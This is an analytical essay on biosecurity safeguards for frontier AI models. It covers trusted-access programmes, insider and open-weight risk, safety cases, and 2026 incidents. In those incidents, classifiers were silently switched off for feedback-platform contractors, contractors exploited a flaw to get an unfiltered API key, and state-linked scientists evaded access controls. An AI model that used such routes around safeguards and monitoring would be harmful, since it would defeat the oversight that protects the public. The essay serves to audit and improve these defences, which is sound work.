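In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define prohibited biology, retrained the classifier on them, and reported about 85% fewer biology-related switches to the weaker model. The change mainly helps people with questions about health, education and clinical work. Fable 5 still hands requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, and Anthropic deliberately blocks some questions that are very likely harmless as a safety margin.

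False alarms would remain a problem even with an excellent classifier, because so few users mean harm. If a million people asked about sensitive biology and ten of them were dangerous, a classifier that caught nine of the ten and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would flag about 10,000 innocent people. Fewer than one in a thousand of those flagged would be dangerous. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the classifier would still flag about 1,000 innocent people along with the nine dangerous ones.

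### The cost to biologists

According to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, AI researchers objected soon after Fable 5's launch, when they learned that it would reroute questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Anthropic had promoted the model for drug discovery. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offers subsidised access to academic laboratories, but says that researchers in biology and chemistry can for now use only the company's Opus-class models. OpenAI's standard safeguards can also create "high friction" for people doing beneficial research, as its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges.

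Nobody has published a good measure of this burden. We can't tell from an 85% reduction how many interruptions remain or how much work they delay. The change helped least for biologists whose research is closest to the danger, including people who study viruses to treat them.

Restricting a model can also weaken security. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* argues that the institutions that prevent, detect and respond to biological threats need tools as powerful as the threats. A restriction might lower an attacker's chance of success but raise the number of deaths by slowing work on vaccines and diagnostic tests. Researchers may also move to a less restricted model, possibly an open-weight one that nobody monitors.

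Scientists whose biology work is blocked on Fable 5 can still use Opus 5, so they lose only the difference between the two models. Anthropic also judged that Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5, could significantly help well-resourced adversaries if it had no safeguards. Blocking almost all biology was reasonable as a temporary measure when Anthropic had no way to identify legitimate users at scale. The restriction becomes harder to defend the longer Anthropic takes to introduce verification, because most of the professional work that Fable 5 still blocks is far beyond what a novice would attempt. Concern about expert adversaries justifies blocking that work, but verifying users is a more direct response to them.

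### Trusted access

Trusted access lets a developer offer one model with different safeguards to different people. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, have identical weights, but Anthropic offers Fable to everyone and Mythos, which has looser restrictions, only to vetted people and organisations. Anthropic first opened Mythos 5 to a small group of outside partners in cyberdefence and infrastructure. It has since begun enrolling life scientists in a programme it is developing with the US government. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, researchers can now apply for advanced capabilities through its Life Sciences Verification Program.

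Some users had exemptions well before that. In February 2026, one large life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other people also had them. A separate product for users with US security clearances had no fixed limit, because the government had already vetted them and kept the product on isolated networks.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists the measures that sit beneath its own access programmes. They include refusal training, filtering or removing dangerous knowledge, training against attempted jailbreaks, and monitoring inputs and outputs. The company then relaxes some restrictions for approved organisations:

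- **Special access.** Selected institutions with service agreements get more detailed answers on subjects with both good and harmful uses. OpenAI still blocks help with weapons and continues to watch for abuse.
- **Access to mainline models.** OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and to have a research purpose that fits their institution's mission.
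- **Access to the strongest biology model.** OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind in April 2026 to selected business customers. They must be working to improve human health, doing legitimate research and maintaining strong security, as Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports.

OpenAI's terms for mainline models address what happens after approval, with provisions for background checks where appropriate, regular reviews of who has access, and a named person who watches for insider threats. Customers must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours, and OpenAI can suspend access at its discretion. But the company relies heavily on what applicants declare about their own controls, although it can ask for supporting documents.

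These conditions also favour large institutions. A pharmaceutical company probably already has someone responsible for insider threats, while a small university laboratory may not. An independent scientist has no institution to vouch for them. A developer that wants its safeguards to hinder legitimate biology less therefore needs a way to vet small groups too, perhaps through universities or public funders that already know them.

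### Insiders

An insider can meet every condition of such a programme. If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins sent the 2001 anthrax letters, the sender had a verifiable identity, a respected employer and a research purpose that matched the employer's mission.

Few scientists want to cause an epidemic, so this risk stays small as long as only the intended people have access. Righetti's central estimate is that 0.3 in every million biologists with laboratory doctorates would try to cause one in a given year. At that rate, 10,000 people with exemptions would make 0.003 attempts a year, or about one every 330 years. The top of his range gives one every 33 years. His figure is mostly guesswork, and people who want to do harm have an extra reason to apply for an exemption. Even so, the calculation suggests that a stolen or shared credential may be more dangerous than the vetted scientist it belongs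 to, because anyone could end up with it.

Two of Anthropic's measures fit that conclusion. It searches for leaked credentials, and since November 2025 it has exempted only individual employees at large organisations who demonstrably need it, instead of whole organisations as before. The change limits how many people could misuse their access or lose their credentials, but it can't reveal what any of them intends.

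Insiders at AI companies might also steal model weights or tamper with safeguards. Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development activities by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour. Until controls like these are in place, one employee could still defeat a safeguard that stops every customer.

### Open-weight models

After an open release, the developer has only the safeguards inside the model, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that refusal training may be less robust in open-weight models. A developer considering an open release should therefore assume that an adversary can modify the model as well as prompt it.

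When OpenAI studied its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, it assumed an adversary able to retrain the model. How often the released version refuses is almost irrelevant against such an adversary, who can remove the refusals. Testers need to measure how capable the model becomes after a skilled team has retrained it for the dangerous purpose. Weak refusals matter little if the retrained model stays below the threshold for dangerous capability, and better refusal training won't make the release safe if it doesn't.

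As in any uplift test, the testers' budget should match the adversary's. But openly released weights will still be available in five years, when retraining may be cheaper and the available data better. A test that uses only today's tools could therefore understate what an adversary will eventually be able to do with the same weights.

Filtering the training data looks more promising, because it removes the knowledge itself. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, left out the genomes of viruses known to infect humans. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes how other researchers later retrained the model on data from 110 harmful viruses of that kind, which gave it some ability at one task related to immunity. That ability was modest, so filtering had still been an obstacle. But filtering can't be the only safeguard if the missing data is easy to find.

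One response is to make the most dangerous data harder to get. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that RAND proposed nine measures in August, aimed at adversaries from lone attackers to state-backed groups. Steph Guerra, RAND's lead author, suggested tiers of access so that only legitimate scientists can use the datasets most open to misuse. Much of the data held by drug companies is already private, and Guerra is more concerned about open tools and data, including those from universities. Tiered access would extend the burdens of trusted access from AI users to biology as a whole, where open data has helped many scientists who might struggle to pass a vetting process. Restricting only a small set of the riskiest data would limit those burdens.

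Safeguards on closed models may also become less useful over time. The Frontier Model Forum points out that as models become cheaper to build, other developers will reach the same capabilities and may release them without protection. Controls outside AI, such as DNA synthesis screening, would still work because suppliers can screen orders whichever model the customer used. When the Forum published its taxonomy in July 2025, screening was not legally required, so an adversary's success could depend on which supplier received the order. AI developers can't fix that alone, but the Forum suggests that they could share threat intelligence and help improve screening software. RAND also lists outbreak preparedness as a deterrent.

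### How a safety case states its adversary

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's argument about known weapons has this form, though Anthropic doesn't call it a safety case. It concludes that neither Anthropic's products nor the theft of its model weights would make individuals or small teams much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer be able to defend the same conclusion about its own products and weights. In February, Anthropic judged that its own argument was strong enough.

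The conclusion names the adversary only by size. The rest of the description comes from the assumptions that support it:

| Assumption about the adversary | Anthropic's reason | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Needs help for weeks or months | Making a weapon is complex | A model that can supply a complete and reliable plan at once |
| Depends on a widely effective jailbreak | Brief or degraded help is of little use in a long project | Such jailbreaks become common, or sell for more than the bounty |
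| Wants help with things the classifiers cover | The company drew its limits broadly | A dangerous use outside those limits |
| Cannot steal the weights | Security is difficult for most attackers to defeat | The adversary has state backing or a skilled insider |

Writing the assumptions down lets a developer decide in advance what to watch. Anthropic says it will reconsider its argument if adversaries need the model for less time than it expected, if there are more of them, or if the route to a weapon becomes simpler. In an earlier version of the argument, published in May 2025, Anthropic acknowledged that it was unsure how likely the different threat models were and that the strength of its safeguards could change as attackers and defenders adapted.

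A reviewer can also use the assumptions to check that the adversary stays the same throughout the safety argument. A developer might test a model with novices, choose classifiers that stop novices, and then conclude that the model is safe from "malicious actors". That conclusion would be too broad even if the testing and the choice of classifiers were sound. Anthropic mostly avoids this mistake because it limits its conclusion to individuals and small teams and says that its security may not stop states.

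In February, Anthropic had no comparable safeguards argument for novel weapons. It listed only continued monitoring of what its models could do, so its case depended on the models being too weak to help. That claim became harder to maintain with Mythos 5. A new case about a well-resourced team could not simply reuse the earlier safeguards argument, because such a team could outbid the bounty, its scientists might need only a few good answers, and a state behind it might be able to steal the weights.

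## Checking the threat model against incidents

In its safety argument for known weapons, Anthropic assumes that a novice who wants lasting help from a model must get past the classifiers, abuse an exemption or steal the weights. In August 2026 the company disclosed that about 50,000 people had not needed to do any of these. A month later it described five cases of possible biological misuse in which the users were trained scientists. Analysts can use the first disclosure to check a threat model's list of routes to the model, and the second to check its choice of adversary.

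### Contractors without classifiers

AI developers pay contractors to talk to their models and rate the answers, then use the ratings in training. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced classifiers that block dangerous biology, but they did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms until April 2026. The Next Web, reporting on Anthropic's 14 August risk report, puts that traffic at around 133 million exchanges. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

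A software flag meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have caught, so no reviewer saw a warning.

Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic acknowledges that many vendors' checks were too weak to stop even a CB-1 adversary, someone with basic training who wants a known weapon. It says such a person could probably have got a job with one of these vendors before April 2026, for instance as a red-teamer, who tries to provoke bad behaviour from a model.

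Anthropic had therefore described a plausible adversary but missed one way that person could get help from a model. February's risk report listed eight ways to get persistent help, but Anthropic now writes that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". A science graduate with little money is the sort of person who might take work on those platforms.

The wording of Anthropic's policy may have made contractors easy to overlook. For known weapons, the version that took effect in July 2026 recommends that developers show that people will not cause a catastrophe through "product surfaces" or stolen weights. A contractor on a feedback platform uses neither. The policy's table of thresholds mentions contractors only in its row on automated research, which also calls for developers to account for internal tools with fewer restrictions than their products. Nothing in the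 known-weapons row would prompt a team to consider contractors, even though this version was written after the gap had closed. Anthropic has not said that the wording caused the omission.

Most of Anthropic's testing could not have found the problem. Its bug bounty pays people to defeat the classifiers, so it doesn't help where the classifiers aren't running. Anthropic had expected public jailbreaks to work only on occasional days, but these contractors had unfiltered access every day for eleven months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, sensibly concludes that someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may well have gone around them. Anthropic uses test prompts to compare cloud providers. If it had also sent them through the feedback platforms, it would probably have found the gap on the first day.

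In a second incident, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software call a model directly. Anthropic confirmed this after an outside tip in April 2026. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took model weights or customer data. Mowshowitz thinks the contractors are unlikely to have used the access for weapons, and would worry far more about someone copying the model's abilities. But a threat model that treats contractors as trusted staff would not have covered this incident either.

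### How much the retrospective review could find

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every human message from the affected period and flag harmful biology content. According to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the review covered only transcripts the company had retained. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 of them as high risk.

| Who produced the flagged transcripts | Number | How many staff reportedly read |
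|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same platforms | 757 | None mentioned |
| People doing deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, but they did find a handful of potentially dual-use conversations, where the same information could serve good or harmful ends. Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

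The review was least thorough for red-teaming, where an adversary would have been hardest to spot because a red-teamer's dangerous questions look like part of the job. Anthropic had itself identified red-teaming as a job that would have given a threat actor access, yet staff read only 30 of the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts. If those 30 were a random sample and none was troubling, the full set could still contain up to about 34 troubling transcripts, at 95% confidence. A small team could have read the other 348 in a few days.

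The short conversations are also less reassuring than they seem, because the novice in Anthropic's threat model could easily spread dozens of questions across many sessions. Each contractor had about 2,700 exchanges with the models on average. A better check would group the transcripts by person and look for anyone who kept returning to the same worrying subject.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 missed. The company may already have the data to find out, because its red-teamers deliberately asked about prohibited biology. If it knows how many such conversations they held, it can calculate the share that Sonnet 5 flagged. Readers would learn much more from that share than from the number of flagged transcripts.

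The best reason to think that no harm resulted is that very few people want to cause an epidemic. Even at Righetti's central rate for biologists with doctorates, the most willing group in his estimate, there would be roughly a 1.4% chance that any of 50,000 people would make an attempt in eleven months. Someone might have taken the job for the access, which would raise the figure, but that person would have had to discover a gap that Anthropic had missed.

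An empty search should lower that 1.4% more if the search was likely to catch an attempt. If the review had a 90% chance of catching one, finding nothing would cut the probability to about 0.14%. With a 50% chance, the probability would fall to 0.7%, and with a 10% chance, only to 1.3%. Before the review, there was no chance of detecting an attempt through the classifiers' logs, so eleven months without an alert gave no reason to lower the probability.

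### Why the rating changed without evidence of harm

Anthropic now rates the risk of known chemical and biological weapons from its models in February as "low". At the time it had published "very low". (It also raised its rating for misaligned AI from "very low" to "low" in August, but for unrelated reasons.)

Raising the risk rating made sense even though the review found no harm. The February rating relied on safeguards that Anthropic believed were running, but they were not running for these people, so the risk had been higher than Anthropic thought. Anthropic also wrote that the discovery implies "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Mowshowitz agrees that this is the right concern, and is troubled by how long such mistakes last and how many people they affect.

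I think the second reason is stronger. Closing the gap fixed the first problem but didn't show that Anthropic's list of routes was now complete. Because Anthropic had missed 50,000 people, it should be less confident in the rest of its list.

### The five cases of September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its section on biology describes five uses of Claude that could support weapons development. Anthropic believes no private company had previously published such evidence about its own platform.

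The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made a virus more harmful. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. That combination worried Anthropic enough to investigate, even though the classifier had blocked every related exchange. Anthropic found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer its services.

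The flag on the feedback platforms made this kind of discovery impossible. Blocked requests can also provide leads, but only if somebody records them.

| Case | Apparent user | What the user concealed | Claude's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Virologists, some with military links, using a shared platform | Location and identity | None at first; later, editing of research documents |
| 2 | A researcher at a credible institution | Location and identity | Weeks of help with planning and data analysis, from weaker models only |
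| 3 | A customer of a reseller, applying on behalf of a state-associated laboratory | Location and identity | A complete draft grant application in about an hour |
| 4 | A researcher in a state-supported programme on toxins | Location | Help with a computational design project |
| 5 | A researcher in a national programme on toxins | Location, and the identity of some materials in progress reports | Help with design work and with writing the reports |

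Anthropic banned the accounts it found and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. In the first case, it also told governments and the other AI companies affected. The platform's operator was back within days of the bans, and scientists whose requests Claude refused could get answers from another company's model. Claude later edited some of the project's research documents, and Anthropic inferred from them that the work had gone beyond a proposal.

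Anthropic could not establish the ultimate purpose of any of this research. It describes the people involved as working scientists and does not claim that they intended harm. They may not have known the purpose themselves. Anthropic gives the example of the Soviet programme Biopreparat, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science. In a programme like that, the adversary is the institution, and checking an individual scientist's intentions would reveal nothing.

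Anthropic was also unsure how far some of the work had gone. In the second case, the plans were at a very early stage, and the company could only infer from the researcher's data that the group probably had the virus in its laboratory.

### Weapons research or ordinary science

News reports differed in whether they presented the same five cases as weapons work or as ambiguous and unresolved. CBS News' headline referred to scientists using Claude "for possible biological weapons", and Barmann highlighted the foreign military laboratory. WDBO described unnamed actors who tried to use the models for research that could have led to biological weapons. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* put more weight on the ambiguity, noting that a legitimate scientist and someone seeking a weapon could ask many of the same questions.

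The evidence for state involvement is fairly good, since four of the five cases involved a military institute, a state-associated laboratory or a government-backed programme. But governments everywhere pay for most virology, so state funding doesn't imply a weapon. The military institute in the first case is more suggestive, though armies also study diseases to protect their soldiers.

Hiding one's location does little to distinguish dangerous projects from harmless ones, because a scientist in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve has to do it to use Claude for anything, including cancer research. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The fifth researcher's choice to describe the materials vaguely in progress reports is harder to explain by access rules, but the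 reason could be commercial or official secrecy as well as guilt.

Anthropic's conclusion is more modest than some of the headlines. It presents the cases as evidence that state actors of concern are doing significant dual-use research and routinely evade its access controls, and says they are not evidence of an imminent biological threat that Claude has made worse. The cases support that conclusion, but they don't establish that anyone was building a weapon.

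### Scientists in a threat model about novices

The people in these cases appeared to have the training, colleagues and laboratory that the novice in most safety frameworks lacks. They used Claude much as they might use a capable research assistant. In the second case, Anthropic estimated that the model gave mainly clerical help with analysis and study design.

CB-2, the threat model for novel weapons, is a closer match, but nothing published about the five cases suggests that Claude replaced a specialist the team lacked. A scientist in a state programme who saves months by using a model therefore meets neither of Anthropic's two thresholds, being too skilled for the first and not dependent enough on the model for the second.

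The safeguards worked roughly as Anthropic designed them to. In the second case, classifiers on the stronger models confined the researcher to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which limited the help available. This supports the company's decision to put lighter safeguards on weaker models, though the researcher still exchanged thousands of messages with those models. In the two toxin cases, the classifier hardly interfered, because it is meant to keep novices away from known weapons and these cases involved expert work on new compounds.

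The third case is a stronger challenge to the safety argument, which assumes that an adversary needs prolonged help. A trained scientist got a whole grant application in an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. A grant application is far from a weapon, and the classifier allowed it because the research focused on weakening a virus. But the assumption about time was made for novices, and Anthropic would need a different one for experts.

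Anthropic concludes that it can offer its most advanced biological capabilities safely only through trusted-access programmes, backed by data retention and information about accounts and institutions. This follows from the cases, because the wording of the requests did not reveal their purpose. The first case also suggests that an applicant could be a genuine civilian scientist with a real grant, so the developer should also ask where the work will take place and who controls the laboratory.

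### Detected cases are a biased sample

Five cases involve scientists and none involve novices. The cases show that expert users of concern exist, but they can't show how common such users are compared with novices, because of how Anthropic found and chose them. They therefore don't establish that developers should have put experts first all along.

The company says its published examples are the most notable and novel activity it identified, not typical misuse. A novice blocked by a classifier at the first question would probably not qualify. Its 30-day search covered only institutions linked to adversarial states, where one would expect trained scientists. The company also banned the users in the two toxin cases for breaking its rules on supported regions. A scientist doing identical work in a supported country would not have broken those rules and might never have attracted attention.

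Anthropic cannot observe people who run an open-weight model on their own computers or use a competitor's product. The cases it reports also overrepresent people who revealed their intent. Anthropic observes that open malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated actor, while more capable actors make their requests look beneficial. If so, the most skilled adversaries are the least likely to appear in a threat report.

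This bias makes it risky to adjust a threat model based on case counts alone. Suppose 100 novices and 10 experts misuse a model, and the developer detects 2% of the novices and 50% of the experts because its investigators concentrate on state institutions. It would find two novices and five experts, and might wrongly conclude that experts were the larger group. With the detection rates reversed, it would find 50 novices and probably no experts. Developers that publish cases should therefore explain how they searched and how many accounts they examined, as Anthropic partly did with its 30-day search.

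Anthropic could also apply the same criteria to a random sample of biologists in supported countries, as a comparison group. If a similar share of their projects had notable dual-use potential, the September cases would look more like ordinary virology and less like the work of unusual adversaries.

Better records would make both positive and negative findings more informative. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic is moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models, partly because a series of requests can reveal a weapons project that no single request would. This is better than keeping nothing, but half of the terrorist plots in Zhang's data took more than 90 days. Unless the company keeps suspicious records for longer, it would see less than a third of such a plot at once. Longer retention would also expose more of every innocent customer's work.

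The same caution applies to comparisons between companies. According to The Next Web, none of Anthropic's rivals has published anything comparable about failures in its own safeguards. They may have had no such failures, or may not have looked for them. A policy that punished Anthropic for its disclosures would discourage other companies from looking.

### When to revise a threat model

Chemical and biological attacks are rare, and the first proof of harm could be a catastrophe, so it would be a mistake to wait for that proof before revising a threat model. The events of 2026 suggest some earlier triggers for revision.

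| Trigger | Example from 2026 | What to reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| People can reach the model by an unlisted route | Contractors on feedback platforms | The list of routes, and who can use each one |
| A safeguard fails, even if nobody exploits it | Classifiers off for eleven months | The risk rating, and any system built in a similar way |
| A user of concern matches no listed adversary | Scientists in state-backed programmes | The adversaries and their order of priority |
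| The model does in one session what once took weeks | A grant application in an hour | Assumptions about how long an adversary needs help |
| Banned users return or switch to another model | The platform operator in the first case | How much one company's enforcement achieves |
| A safeguard blocks many legitimate users | Claude Fable 5's original biology limits | Where the safeguard draws its line |

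The last trigger is easy to neglect because it leads to looser safeguards. When Anthropic redrew Fable 5's limits, it asked internal and external experts for comments, then checked that the retrained classifier still caught harmful requests. A company should run that check every time it relaxes a safeguard.

Each of these triggers should lead to a written decision about whether the threat model still holds, with reasons that someone can examine later. A trigger should not automatically add an adversary to the model or make a rule stricter, because one strange account may be a mistake, and a threat model that changed with every incident would be useless for planning.

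The decision should also come quickly. The gap on the feedback platforms closed in April, but the public rating of "very low" stood until the middle of August. Anthropic (2026) refined how it updates the risks of individual models between scheduled reports in May, according to its policy's change log. The feedback gap was a fault in a platform serving many models, so a rule about individual models might not have covered it. A rule requiring an update whenever a company found that a published safety argument relied on a false assumption would have covered both kinds of problem.

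People outside the team that wrote the threat model are also more likely to notice what it leaves out. An outsider's tip exposed the API-key incident. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern Anthropic, has been able to request an external review of the company's risk reports, but by August it had not done so. A reviewer could start by asking for a list of everyone who can send messages to the model and the safeguards that run on each person's traffic.

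## Deciding how much of a threat model to publish

Outside critics can't judge a safeguard unless the developer tells them which adversary it is meant to stop. But a threat model detailed enough for them to check fully would also reveal which steps are hardest, where an AI model helps most and which defences are weak.

Some parts of a threat model would help an attacker much more than others. People who want a weapon already know their own training, budget and motives, so they learn little from a description of themselves. They lack the route to the weapon and a way around the safeguards. A developer can therefore publish much more about who the adversaries are than about how they would carry out an attack.

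### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) warns that publishing can create information hazards, where the content itself helps someone cause harm, and attention hazards, where publication draws people to an idea they might otherwise have overlooked. The brief sorts information into three tiers by who should see it.

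| Tier | Audience | What belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, scientific field, broad study design, participants' expertise, models tested, example tasks, method of analysis, main findings and limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and trusted researchers | Fully specified threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results, and how testers enhanced the model |
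| 3 | Those responsible for fixing the problem, such as the developer and sometimes a government | Specific vulnerabilities, details of training data, and private datasets |

Readers can partly infer the assumed adversary from the participants' expertise, which is in the public tier. If a trial recruited undergraduates with little laboratory practice, its designers were probably worried about novices. Readers still wouldn't know what aim, budget or model access the designers assumed the adversary had.

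The tiers are defaults, and several items can move between tiers depending on the results. A developer would normally publish its main findings, but not a finding that confirms a specific new biological threat. A developer can share a vulnerability with a wider audience after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

The Frontier Model Forum notes that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. If the model has crossed a threshold, the developer may publish little more than an overall risk level. This is reasonable because details about what a model can't do are less useful to an attacker. But the public then sees less evidence as models become more dangerous. And if a company publishes detailed results for every model that falls short of the threshold and then stops, anyone can guess that its latest model has crossed it. A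 developer could avoid much of this problem by deciding before each test what it will publish regardless of the result, except for vulnerabilities it hasn't fixed.

The brief also recommends keeping full threat models for the most destructive attacks "mostly private", even within trusted networks. Mistakes in these threat models would do the most harm, and the fewest people would be able to criticize them.

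The Forum's members are the companies whose work these rules would expose or conceal. The rules favour caution, allowing information to reach a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it is safe. An unnecessary redaction does a company little harm, and outsiders can rarely identify one. According to the brief, many experts wanted developers to publish how testers enhance a model's abilities before measuring them, but the Forum found too little consensus and put this information in Tier 2. It suggests that developers could still publish the number of hours spent on this work, which would help readers judge whether the testers tried as hard as the adversary would.

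### What Anthropic published and withheld in February 2026

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report roughly follows the Forum's tiers. The table covers its chapter on known weapons and the related appendices.

| Subject | Anthropic states | Anthropic summarises | Anthropic redacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Individuals or groups with modest resources who attempt mass murder | Their motives | Nothing marked |
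| Making a weapon | That it is complex and takes months | What help a non-expert would need | Nothing marked |
| Tests | Scores and some thresholds | Tasks and grading | Nothing marked |
| Ways to get lasting help from a model | Seven of the eight | Why it considers most of them unlikely | One route, and part of another |
| Users exempt from the classifiers | Approximate numbers | Manual vetting | Details of the vetting and of how it judges an organisation's risk |
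| Jailbreaks | The size of the bounty | How much they degrade the model's answers | Further detail on that effect |
| Unidentified subjects | Nothing | Nothing | A subsection on safeguards, a recent change to them, and an appendix |

The chapter contains ten marked redactions. None are in its description of the adversary, because Anthropic wrote that description as a summary and had nothing to black out. The number of redactions therefore understates how much Anthropic left out. The chapter on novel weapons has no marked redactions, but it lacks detail partly because Anthropic, as it admitted, had not yet developed detailed threat models.

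Anthropic was more open than the Forum recommends in one respect. It disclosed that it had not finished fixing the most recent jailbreak it knew of, without describing the method. The Forum would share even such a general warning only within trusted networks. Anthropic's disclosure seems right, because it gave attackers very little and showed readers that fixes were a weak point. People who look for jailbreaks under its bounty programme must sign a non-disclosure agreement, which keeps the methods in the private tier.

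Anthropic also listed the attackers its security does not aim to stop: state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing, and sophisticated insiders. Readers can see from this list which attackers the safety argument does not cover, and a state learns little from it that it couldn't find out by attempting an attack.

The redacted route shows how secrecy can hide gaps in a threat model. The route evidently didn't cover contractors, because Anthropic later said it had not considered its human feedback platforms as a risk. But in February, a reader who noticed that the list didn't mention contractors could reasonably have assumed that the redacted entry covered them. A one-line label saying what kind of person could use the hidden route would have let outsiders ask about contractors months earlier.

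Anthropic attributes most of the chapter's redactions to public safety, but gives no reason for omitting the route or the change to its safeguards. Elsewhere in the report, it cites intellectual property as a reason for redaction. Stating the reason for each redaction is useful because one that protects a trade secret deserves less deference than one that protects the public.

### Scores for published risk modelling

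SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores twelve companies on 65 criteria. In its section on risk modelling, 40% of the marks are for publishing risk models, with dangerous details redacted. Another 40% are for defining a method, updating it after adversarial testing, and ranking scenarios by severity and probability. The last 20% are for having independent experts check the models. Scores range from 4% to 41%.

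| Developer | Overall | Publication | Method | Outside validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 41% | 50% | 39% | 25% |
| xAI | 31% | 50% | 2% | 50% |
| Anthropic | 29% | 25% | 21% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 18% | 25% | 9% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 13% | 25% | 9% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 5% | 0% | 8% | 10% |
| Magic and NAVER | 4% each | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic's 50% score for outside validation has little to do with weapons, because it is based mainly on a plan for independent audits of the company's security. The assessors found no similar commitment for its main risk areas.

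The need to keep dangerous information from attackers can't explain most of these low scores. More than half of the marks are for method and validation, and a company could earn nearly all of those without publishing any scenarios. Eight of the twelve scored zero for defining a method. A company could say that it uses fault trees, which work backwards from a disaster to its possible causes, without helping attackers.

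A low score doesn't prove that a company hasn't done the work. The assessors read only the companies' frameworks, so they gave no credit for system cards or risk reports. They scored Anthropic on its May 2025 policy, which predates the February report. They also accept that some companies may do more internally than they disclose, and that detailed commitments could expose a company to legal liability. A company may therefore score low because it withheld information that could help someone build a weapon, because it feared lawsuits, because it published the work elsewhere, or because it hasn't done the work. Anthropic's admission about novel weapons is direct evidence that one of the highest-scoring companies has left work undone. Outsiders can't tell which explanation applies to most of the others.

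Companies can also raise their scores by publishing what the Forum advises against. xAI has published a five-step account of how someone might use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon, and SaferAI calls it the industry's leading practice. A more detailed version would earn a higher score, but enough detail would make it the kind of fully specified threat model that the Forum reserves for trusted networks. Companies could improve their scores more safely by explaining their methods and naming the experts who checked them.

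### Outside reviewers with confidential access

Another option is to show the full threat model to independent reviewers and let them publish their conclusions. Anthropic announced in October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

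METR's published reviews of Anthropic's February reports covered sabotage by AI models and the automation of AI research, not chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic gives its other evaluators, including the consultancy Accenture and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, less access than it gives METR and more limited rights to publish. SecureBio is the obvious candidate to review biological risk, but it also advised Anthropic on its chemical and biological threat models and helped design some of the tests. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company, but that rule doesn't stop an organisation from reviewing work it contributed to. A biosecurity group that had no part in the original work would be a more convincing reviewer.

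OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. They will examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The individual agreements are narrow. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Neither project covers the misuse of models to make weapons. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appears much more restrictive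 than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot falls short of the pledge.

OpenAI separately arranges some outside biological testing. For GPT-5, it had outsiders assess areas including the feasibility of planning laboratory work. Such a test can show what a model can do, but not whether the company has chosen the right adversary or matched its safeguards to that adversary.

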